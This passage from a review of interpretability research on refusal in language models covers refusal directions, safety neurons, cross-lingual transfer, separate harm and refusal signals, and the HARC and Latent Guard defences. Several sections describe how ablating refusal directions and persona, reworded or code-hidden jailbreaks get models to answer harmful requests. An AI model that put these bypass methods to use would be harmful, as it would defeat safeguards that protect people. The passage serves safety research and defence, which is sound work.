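The single-direction view can be true at the same time as the neuron view. An MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons write, so its effect on the refusal score is also a sum:

MLP's contribution = sum over neurons of activation × (unit direction · neuron's vector)

Suppose that an MLP has three neurons and that the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8), as before.

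| Neuron | Activation | Vector it writes | Contribution to the refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| C | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

The total is 2.0. Neuron B is the most active but contributes nothing, because its vector is perpendicular to the direction. Disabling A and C brings the contribution to zero, and so does removing the direction from the MLP's output. It is impossible to tell from the refusal score alone whether it comes from two neurons or 20,000. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that about 5% of neurons account for most of a model's safe behaviour, even if later layers respond only to the total.

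Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, use this arithmetic to define safety neurons as MLP neurons whose output during a refusal has a large component along the refusal direction. They compute that direction from the tokens of the reply, so it differs slightly from the one Arditi and colleagues used. They also identify "refusal heads", attention heads that write along the same direction. Disabling the top safety neurons reduced the refusal heads' contribution to refusal, while disabling random components did not. Chu and colleagues had not changed the heads themselves, so at least some neurons influence refusal through later parts of the model as well as by adding to the total.

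Some evidence suggests that neuron searches find the same thing without using the refusal direction. Kazemi and colleagues picked a neuron using activations and gradients (estimates of how much a small change in the neuron would affect the output). Its vector was also closer to the refusal direction than that of any other neuron in its layer.

But a neuron that writes along the direction may have other functions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examines neurons in QwQ-32B linked to the model saying that it is being tested. They were 4.1 to 6.5 times as likely as random neurons from the same layers to be among the 0.1% most closely aligned with the refusal direction. Changing these neurons to affect one behaviour could therefore affect the other.

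MLP neurons also contribute only part of the residual stream, because attention writes to it too. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, treated each layer's attention and MLP as separate components and removed the refusal direction from the output of some of them. In four models, removing it from 28% to 48% of the components before the measured layer had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. In Mistral Small 3.2, removing it from ten of the 35 components, two attention and eight MLP, was enough for the full effect.

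Attention accounted for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The MLPs' contributions were more spread out, and some pushed against refusal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of Llama 2's safety neurons are in attention. A search limited to MLPs therefore probably misses much of what produces the direction. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction from only the components that Siu and colleagues had left out still produced 34.6% of the full effect, so the signal in that model is partly redundant.

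Siu and colleagues also claim that the direction is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's coordinates. If so, individual coordinates would matter more than Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotation suggests. The evidence for concentration is weak, because 51% to 54% of the coordinates accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length, and a direction with coordinates drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%. A direction can therefore look concentrated by this measure without any special relationship to the coordinates.

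### The same direction in other languages

The refusal direction transfers between languages much better than the low overlap of their safety neurons might suggest.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, up to 29.2% in most other languages, and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the refusal direction found with English prompts made models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked across languages, and models then typically answered around 90% or more of the harmful requests.

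Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that the directions for different languages are nearly parallel. They attribute the remaining differences in safety to how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, which they measure with a silhouette score. The score is close to 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models they measured. However, separation can't be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, German scored lower than Yoruba (0.22 versus 0.32), yet the model answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is inflated because its harmful prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

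Two languages can have low neuron overlap and still share a direction, because an overlap percentage counts every neuron equally, while a direction gives more weight to neurons that contribute more. If two languages share only three of their ten safety neurons, but those three account for most of the total contribution, the directions will be almost parallel.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found something close to this. They treated the outputs of MLP weight matrices as neurons, selected 5,000 safety neurons for each of six languages, and kept the ones that appeared in all six lists. The shared neurons made up 21% of each list in Qwen3-8B and 27% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling each language's full list raised the average rate of harmful answers in Qwen3-8B from 16.4% to 76.8%. Disabling only the shared neurons raised it to 69.1%, so they accounted for 87% of the increase.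 In Llama 3.1 8B, they accounted for 90%.

These percentages may overstate how much the shared neurons contribute to the refusal score. If disabling them already takes most requests below the boundary, disabling other neurons as well can't change many more replies, even if those neurons also contribute a lot. Still, the experiment shows that a small overlap can be enough to control refusal in all six languages. Xie and colleagues also averaged the shared neurons' activations during English and Chinese refusals and added the averages while models processed requests in other languages. Harmful answers became less common, much as they do when researchers add a refusal direction.

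Languages vary in how many safety neurons they share. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to be safer in languages that share more of them with English. In models that process images as well as text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that safety neurons found in German transfer better to French and Spanish than those found in Chinese do.

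More recent work has also found limits to how well the direction transfers. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three languages that have little training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Language of the requests | No intervention | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
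|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

The model already answered most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so there was little room for an increase. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the available room each intervention used:

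effect = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Removing the English direction has an effect of 0.81 on Bashkir and 0.89 on Tajik by this measure. Removing the Tajik direction has no effect on Tajik requests, and removing the Bashkir direction makes the model answer fewer Bashkir requests. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language. This slightly overstates the case for Tajik, because removing its direction produces 63% of the possible effect in Belarusian and 30% in English. Transfer between languages seems to be a matter of degree, although the evidence comes from one model and machine-translated prompts.

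Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages when its activations move far enough along that direction. It usually fails to refuse at least partly because harmful requests in these languages don't move its activations far enough.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reach a similar conclusion from 18 languages and three models. They fitted five perpendicular refusal directions per model and found that only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts across languages. They take this to mean that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional, even if English refusals involve several directions. The method may explain part of this result, because they started the first direction from the difference between refused and answered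 prompts in English, and a direction perpendicular to that difference contains none of it. In the languages with the least training data, even the first direction barely separated harmful from harmless prompts.

Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents, and the transfer results do not settle it. The Tajik direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, but the model answers nearly all of both, so the difference should contain little that is specific to refusal. The direction may therefore be weak because a useful one has to come from prompts the model refuses. But Qwen2.5 14B also separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly in Tajik, with a silhouette score of 0.065 compared with 0.356 in English, so a direction that represented only harm would be weak in Tajik too.

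The two explanations are easier to distinguish in languages with somewhat more training data, such as Turkish and Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and found that the classifiers still identified harmful requests well in these languages, even when the models often answered them. The classifiers may have relied partly on individual words, because each harmless prompt was a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrases replaced. But if they did detect harm, the models' activations contained information about it that did not lead to refusal.

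## The view that judging harm and deciding to refuse are separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, propose that models have two signals, one for how harmful a request is and one for whether the model will refuse it. They tested the idea on chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a model's activations can show that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, which is hard to explain if each prompt has only one score.

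### Two tokens, two groupings

Zhao, Huang and colleagues started from the observation that models refused harmful requests much less often without the chat template's post-instruction tokens. Leaving these tokens out removes no information about the request, so refusal seems to form at them, at least in some cases. To see what changes there, the researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, both of which can draw on the entire request.

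The contrast behind the refusal direction mixes harm with refusal, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues added mismatched cases, in which the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. None of the requests used a jailbreak. At each layer, they averaged the activations separately for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which average the mismatched requests were closer to.

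| Request | Closer at the last instruction token to | Closer at the last token of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also looked at the other post-instruction tokens and at the tokens just before the end of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only position where the activations for both harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused grouped by harm in all three models.

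They point out that the right-hand column could also mean that the model answers some harmful requests because it has misjudged them. In that case, the activations at the end of the prompt could still represent its judgment of harm, even though that judgment is wrong. Grouping alone can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, taken at the last instruction token, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests makes the models refuse them. Because the two directions overlap so little, adding 10 units of the harmfulness direction directly raises the refusal score by only about 1 unit. Most of its effect on refusal probably comes from later layers that respond to the harm signal.

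*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a similar split in conversations that build towards a harmful answer over several turns. Directions read at the instruction separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions read after it, and the two sets of directions were only weakly similar.

### The reply inversion test

Since both directions can make a model refuse, refusals alone can't show whether the directions differ in meaning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues test this by describing what a user wants, asking the model whether the request could cause harm, and telling it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct reply therefore sounds like agreement when the request is harmful and like refusal when it is harmless.

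Zhao, Huang and colleagues give one example of each kind.

| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" (direction added) |

Changing the strength of the harmfulness direction affects the model's answer as a change in its harm judgement should. Increasing it makes the model judge the cake dangerous, and decreasing it makes the model judge the bomb safe. The refusal direction doesn't change the answer about the cake, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that it mostly triggers refusal without changing the judgement.

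The bomb is the more informative case because the steering changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should have kept the answer at "Certainly". The unchanged "No" about the cake could just mean that the same steering did nothing there.

The bomb example also weakens the conclusion about the cake, because it shows that the refusal direction can push the model towards "No" whatever the right answer is. When that happens, the answer no longer reveals the model's judgement. Refusal steering could have made the cake seem somewhat more harmful, and the model would still have answered "No" if the push towards "No" was stronger. The test is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the harm judgement unchanged.

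One reader made a different objection, that "No" directly answers the question, whereas a model that refuses would decline to answer it. The reader argued that if adding the refusal direction produces "No", it has failed to produce a refusal, so the direction may not control refusal at all. The authors replied that the name describes what the direction usually does, and that steering along it brings out words with a refusing sense, which vary with the context. They accepted that this may be shallower than what the reader called a "true refusal". They also said that when the prompt doesn't ask for "Certainly" or "No", the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still gives something close to "No".

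A direction that favours refusal words doesn't amount to a decision to refuse, and the late neurons in Qwen3-4B already showed that one can occur without the other. The case for a separate harm signal doesn't depend on whether the other signal is a decision, but calling that signal "deciding to refuse" may overstate what it does.

### Using the harm judgement as a detector

If a model's activations signal harm even in requests it fails to refuse, developers could read that signal directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that does this without a second model. It classifies a request by whether the activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B on successful jailbreaks and on the two kinds of mismatched request.

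Latent Guard's largest reported advantage over Llama Guard 3 was on persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it. With Qwen2, Latent Guard identified 75% of these prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 had answered these requests, so its activations often contained a usable harm signal even when it did not refuse. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had refused. On other kinds of prompt, it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3.

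Zhao, Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, but their harm signal barely changed, and Latent Guard still worked. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning mainly breaks the connection between the judgement and the refusal. According to the project page, the refusal signal also barely changed, but the published abstract makes this claim only about the harm signal. If the project page is right, a fine-tuned model can answer a request while its refusal signal is still active, so something after that signal must have changed.

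A detector of this kind depends on the direction representing harm rather than something correlated with it. Harmful and harmless prompt sets often differ in vocabulary, phrasing and punctuation, and a difference of means captures those differences too. The mismatched requests and the inversion test are useful partly because differences of style can't easily explain their results. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A detector built from one category might therefore miss harm in another.

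### How the harm signal could lead to refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the two signals in different parts of the network. They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the output of each attention and MLP block. For refusal, they converted the residual stream into word probabilities before and after each block:

refusal evidence = log(total probability of refusing words / total probability of complying words)

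refusal writing = evidence after the block − evidence before it

If the evidence for refusal is 1.0 before an MLP and 1.8 after it, the MLP has added 0.8. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average contribution for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a block that adds the same amount for every prompt scores zero.

Weng and colleagues tested 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In all of them, harm was easier to detect in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, especially in early layers. The MLPs contributed more to refusal, mostly in late layers. To test for a connection, the researchers altered attention in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal evidence. Restoring the original outputs of later MLPs removed much of the shift, while restoring later attention outputs removed substantially less. This supports the sequence that the neuron studies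 suggested, from early attention to late MLPs. However, the measure of contribution to refusal favours late layers, because early activations do not yet convert well into words.

The two signals also differ in timing in models that reason before they answer. In six such Qwen models, the harm signal remained detectable throughout the reasoning. Writing of the refusal signal was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then rose sharply just before the answer began.

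Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked which information refusal depends on. He built a "moral subspace" for OLMo-3 7B from directions that separate moral from neutral text, then swapped parts of it between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping larger parts had a greater effect on the model's moral judgements, but affected its refusals no more than swapping a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In this model, refusal seems to depend on harm in particular and on little of the model's wider moral knowledge. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B did respond to broad moral content, so the link between judgement and refusal may vary between model families.

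### Three kinds of jailbreak

With two signals, a jailbreak can work in more than one way. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues mapped successful jailbreaks against Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at a post-instruction token. The map below comes from layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so scores along them can vary independently.

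| Prompts | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | Low | Low | Answers |
| Plain harmful requests | High | High | Refuses |
| Harmful requests with a persona for the model | High | Low | Answers |
| Harmful requests reworded by another model | Below the harmless level | High | Answers |
| Harmful requests hidden in code | Low | Low | Answers |

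The persona prompts fit the account of Zhao, Huang and colleagues because they produce a harm signal but the refusal signal stays low. The code prompts look much like harmless requests on both measures. The reworded prompts come from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a request. Their harm signal was negative in nearly all layers, and Chua and colleagues suggest the revised requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Latent Guard relies on the harm signal, so it would probably miss prompts like these.

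The model answers the reworded prompts even though their refusal signal is active, which is hard to explain with a single threshold. A threshold on the refusal score would have to lie between the scores of reworded prompts and those of plain harmful ones. That seems unlikely in Llama 3.1 8B, because the results from Epifantsev and colleagues put its boundary much closer to the harmless average.

A rule that combines the signals would fit better:

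refuse if (a × harm score + b × refusal score) > τ

In an invented example, a and b are both 1 and τ is 5. A plain harmful request with scores of 5 and 5 totals 10, so the model refuses. A persona prompt with 5 and −1 totals 4, and a reworded prompt with −3 and 4 totals 1, so the model answers both. Adding 6 to either score of a harmless request at (0, 0) makes the model refuse it, which matches the steering results. Nobody has fitted this rule to the map, but the example shows how an active refusal signal could fail to produce a refusal.

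The map also conflicts with part of the paper's summary. Chua and colleagues list among their contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but the reworded prompts activate it. The abstract's claim that jailbreaks suppress one direction or the other is more accurate. Still, the measurements don't establish suppression, because a low score can mean either that something pushed the signal down or that nothing in the prompt raised it.

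The pattern for reworded prompts may not generalize. In Qwen2.5 7B, these prompts had moderate to high scores on both signals. Weng and colleagues also tested PAIR prompts in three models and found almost the reverse of the Llama result, with a fairly strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. They measured the refusal signal by its effect on refusing and complying words, while Chua and colleagues measured movement along a direction. A prompt could move an activation along the refusal direction without making refusing words more likely. If that happened in Llama, the "active" signal there would not be much of a refusal signal.

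The particular model could matter too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models from separate pretraining runs and measured how often each prompt got past refusal. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies from one pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. The researchers did not examine internal signals, but their result is a reason not to assume that a jailbreak works the same way inside every model.

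### Misjudged requests and unused judgements

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it misjudged the request or because its judgement did not lead to a refusal. Both failures look the same from the outside, so refusal rates can't show which one needs fixing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that they need opposite remedies. If the harm signal is missing, the model needs more or better safety data, but if the signal is present and unused, developers need to repair the step from judgement to refusal.

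Over-refusal can also be separated into a judgement of harm and a decision to refuse, although the evidence is less clear. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmless requests it refuses are closer to those of other harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. This suggests that the model judges these requests correctly but refuses them anyway. Weng and colleagues found that such requests have a stronger harm signal than harmless requests the model answers, though a weaker one than plainly harmful requests. Both findings can hold if the harm signal for these requests is slightly raised, but not enough to move them out of the harmless group.

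Weng and colleagues tested whether using both signals helps in practice. Their system, Sentinel, reads a harm score from attention and a refusal score from the MLPs before the model replies. It then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither. They tried it on eight models with three groups of prompts: jailbreaks that had mostly worked, harmless requests that the models had mostly refused, and ordinary requests. The average error over the three groups was 61.6% with no reminders. It fell to 38.1% when Sentinel used only the harm score, 35.0% when it used only the refusal score, and 30.3% when it used both. Each score therefore contains some information that the other lacks. Even with both, more than a third of the jailbreaks succeeded, and the models refused more than half of the harmless requests in the second group.

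### Harm signals during the reply

A model that misjudges a request may still register harm once it starts writing the answer. To look for this, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of replies and computed two more directions:

reply harmfulness direction = average for harmful replies − average for harmless replies

reply refusal direction = average for refusals − average for harmful replies

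Chua and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B to obtain replies to harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then measured the replies to successful jailbreaks. For persona and reworded prompts, both signals were about as strong as for plain harmful requests. For code prompts, the signals were weaker but still distinguished the replies from harmless ones. So a harm signal that was missing at the end of the prompt often appeared during the answer. They think it comes too late, because the model has already begun to comply.

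The harm signal is easier to interpret than the refusal signal. The reply refusal direction is built to point away from harmful replies, so high scores for harmful replies are odd. Chua and colleagues took each group's score at the token where it was strongest, so their map shows that the signals appear at some point in the reply, but not how long they last.

The separation of harm from refusal is clearer in some models, layers and tokens than in others. At layer 27, the cosine similarity between the two reply directions is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen2.5 7B, which is high enough that Qwen's replies vary largely along one direction.

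### Training the signals to rise together

If some jailbreaks work because one signal is active without the other, training a model to activate both should make it harder to jailbreak. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is a fine-tuning method based on this idea. On a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty for each signal that falls short of a target m:

penalty = max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

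The signals here are cosine similarities. With a target of 0.5, a prompt whose harm signal is 0.5 and whose refusal signal is −0.1 has a penalty of 0.6, all of it from the refusal signal. Training reduces the penalty by raising that signal. On harmless prompts, any positive signal is penalized. The method applies the same penalties to replies. It also trains on ordinary examples of refusal and discourages changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts.

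Chua and colleagues tested the method with four kinds of jailbreak. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it served the harmful request. They call the average score "attack success", although it is not the share of attacks that worked. It fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B, by a factor of about 4.7 in each. Over-refusal on the safe prompts in XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama. Training Llama on refusals alone, with the same data, reduced attack success to 0.157 but raised over-refusal to 23.9%.

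The penalties account for only part of the improvement. Chua and colleagues trained a version with the refusal examples and the protection for harmless answers, but no penalties on the signals, and compared it with the full method on three of the jailbreaks. In Llama, this version lowered attack success from 0.492 to 0.233 and the full method lowered it to 0.120, so about 70% of the reduction came without the penalties. In Qwen, the share was about half. Applying the penalties only at the prompt worked as well as the full method against jailbreaks in Llama and slightly better in Qwen, so training on the reply signals mainly helped to limit over-refusal.

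The results for different jailbreaks match the map fairly well. After training, persona and reworded prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests. Code prompts stayed near the harmless ones, and their attack success in Llama fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the code prompts having almost none of either signal, which gives the penalty little to act on. That explanation can't be quite right, because a cosine similarity changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data did not include the code prompts, and what the model learned from other harmful requests did not carry over to them.

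The protection is also easy to undo. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama on harmful examples, attack success returned to its original level after about 160 examples, roughly as quickly as in a model trained only on refusals. They attribute this to the method changing only a small part of the residual stream, which further training can easily change back.

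## The view that refusal is spread over many overlapping features

A chat model can decline a request because it is dangerous, because it depends on a photo the user forgot to attach, or because nobody could know the answer. According to the many-features view, these refusals share some internal features and differ in others, so one direction or a short list of neurons can't fully describe them. Researchers have found many directions that change refusal, as well as features that affect refusal only when others are removed.

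### Refusal cones

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from average activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead trained directions, adjusting each one until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with little change to other replies.

In seven models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, the trained directions controlled refusal about as well as differences of means, with fewer side effects. Removing the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. Some of the drop in scores that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test therefore probably comes from parts of their direction that aren't necessary for refusal.

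Wollschläger and colleagues then trained several perpendicular basis directions together, so that mixtures of them would control refusal too. The mixtures form a cone:

direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, where no λ is negative

With two basis directions, b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which subtracts some of b₂ and could therefore cancel the refusal that b₁ adds.

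To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one while the model responded to harmful requests. They report cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but many directions in Gemma 2 2B's five-dimensional cone had little effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, the weakest directions became less effective with each added dimension, and this happened faster in smaller models. Larger models have longer residual-stream vectors, which may leave room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal.

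A single refusal score can also produce the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues present as evidence against a single refusal direction. Suppose the refusal direction is again (0.6, 0.8), so that a harmful prompt at (3, 4) scores 5. Adding b₁, b₂ or any mixture of them raises the score. Removing b₁ leaves (0, 4), which scores 3.2, and removing b₂ leaves (3, 0), which scores 1.8. If the refusal boundary is at 4, the model answers in both cases.

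Five dimensions are harder to explain this way. If a prompt's score comes equally from five perpendicular directions, removing one still leaves 80% of it. For that to stop the refusal, the boundary would have to be very close to the prompt's original score, but results from Epifantsev and colleagues put Llama 3.1 8B's boundary much nearer the harmless average. However, this arithmetic covers only one layer, and removing a direction throughout the model can also weaken what later layers add along the other four.

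### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

At a single layer, perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other. If v and r are perpendicular unit directions, removing v from an activation x leaves its score along r unchanged:

r · (x − v(v · x)) = r · x

Later layers can still connect the directions v and r. Suppose a prompt scores 4 along v and 2 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v score to the r score. The r score rises to 4. If researchers remove v before that layer, the r score stays at 2.

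Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in practice. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction and measured how strongly each appeared in the activations for 128 harmful prompts. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By penalizing violations during training, they found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal. Each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect, but all did clearly better than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means.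 Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. The independent directions probably affect partly different processes.

Those processes could still lead to one decision, because two independent directions can both contribute to a third signal. The test checks only whether removing one direction changes the other. The training penalty covered only the first 90% of layers, so the directions could interact in the last few. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction towards the same example replies, which they had produced using the difference of means. A search with more varied examples might find directions that differ more.

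### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues collected prompts in 11 categories based on reasons for refusing, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a difference of means between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, repeated samples from one category gave nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Directions for different categories were usually much less similar, at 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety prompts and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13.

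Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. They report that as a model refused more harmful prompts, it also refused more harmless ones, and that this trade-off was nearly the same for all 11 directions. At high strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. That result is weak evidence that the directions are alike, because any steering strong enough to make a model refuse everything would produce it.

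Their results for moderate steering in Llama 3 8B are more informative. The table shows the change from the unsteered model in percentage points.

| Direction used for steering | Rise in refusals of harmful prompts | Rise in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 16 | 5 |
| General safety prompts | 14 | 5 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 5 |
| Requests with no determinate answer | 5 | 8 |
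| Incomplete requests | 2 | 4 |

Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points may be noise. Even so, the safety directions were more selective than the directions for unanswerable and incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are distinguishable at moderate steering strength, and the claim of a nearly identical trade-off holds best when steering is strong.

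The directions also affect how a model refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, a judge model classified every refusal as citing the model's own limits. In 76% of cases, steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced complaints that the request was unclear. The type of refusal matched the direction less closely in Llama, where the first direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

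Different topics could have caused these differences in style, so Joad and colleagues rewrote 32 safety prompts to keep their topics but ask for things the model can't do. Steering Gemma along the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. When they rewrote safety prompts as unclear requests instead, refusals that cited unclear wording fell from 14 to 11. The directions therefore carry some information about the reason for refusing, but a clearly harmful request may still produce a safety refusal.

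### A shared core and specialised features

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoder features. For each of 11 categories, they ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in every list, and the researchers call these a shared core. The other features, such as one for requests to draw portraits, are specific to some categories.

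Categories can share features and still have different directions if they use the features in different proportions. Suppose one category activates two perpendicular features at strengths 4 and 1, and another activates them at 1 and 4. The cosine similarity between their directions is 8/17, or about 0.47, even though both categories use the same features.

The evidence for the size of the core is weak. Joad and colleagues steered with only the top ten features because lower-ranked ones added noise, but their estimate of the core depends on lists of 1,000 features. A feature's meaning can also depend on the prompts used to interpret it. Joad and colleagues labelled one feature as "missing-input/external-content requests" in the combined data and as "malware and doxxing requests" in the crime data.

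Removing directions gives better evidence that some refusals need additional components. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety category, but it still refused 34% to 45% in the four categories about missing information, unanswerable questions and its abilities.

They also report that directions from individual categories transfer poorly to other categories, while a direction from a mixture of all 11 removes 70% to 87% of refusals. However, Gemma's direction for incomplete requests removed no refusals, even of incomplete requests, so its failure on other categories is not evidence of poor transfer. The 70% to 87% range also includes a direction from a single dataset for Qwen and the best of five attempts with specially filtered prompts for Llama and Gemma. Simple mixtures of all the categories removed only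 27% to 46% of refusals on average.

A better comparison would keep the prompts as similar as possible. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number, and another because answering would be unsafe, such as a request for a real person's private number. The other two prompts are harmless versions with similar wording.

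Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. This is higher than for most pairs of safety and non-safety categories in Joad and colleagues' data, so differences between prompts may explain part of the distance between those pairs. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in later layers.

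Even if a direction contains many features, they may not all cause refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction of a small Qwen3 model into several features. One promotes "as", a common opening for refusals, in English and Chinese. It is the only feature with a tested causal effect, and the evidence for the others is correlational.

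### Backup features

A feature can also matter without being active. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

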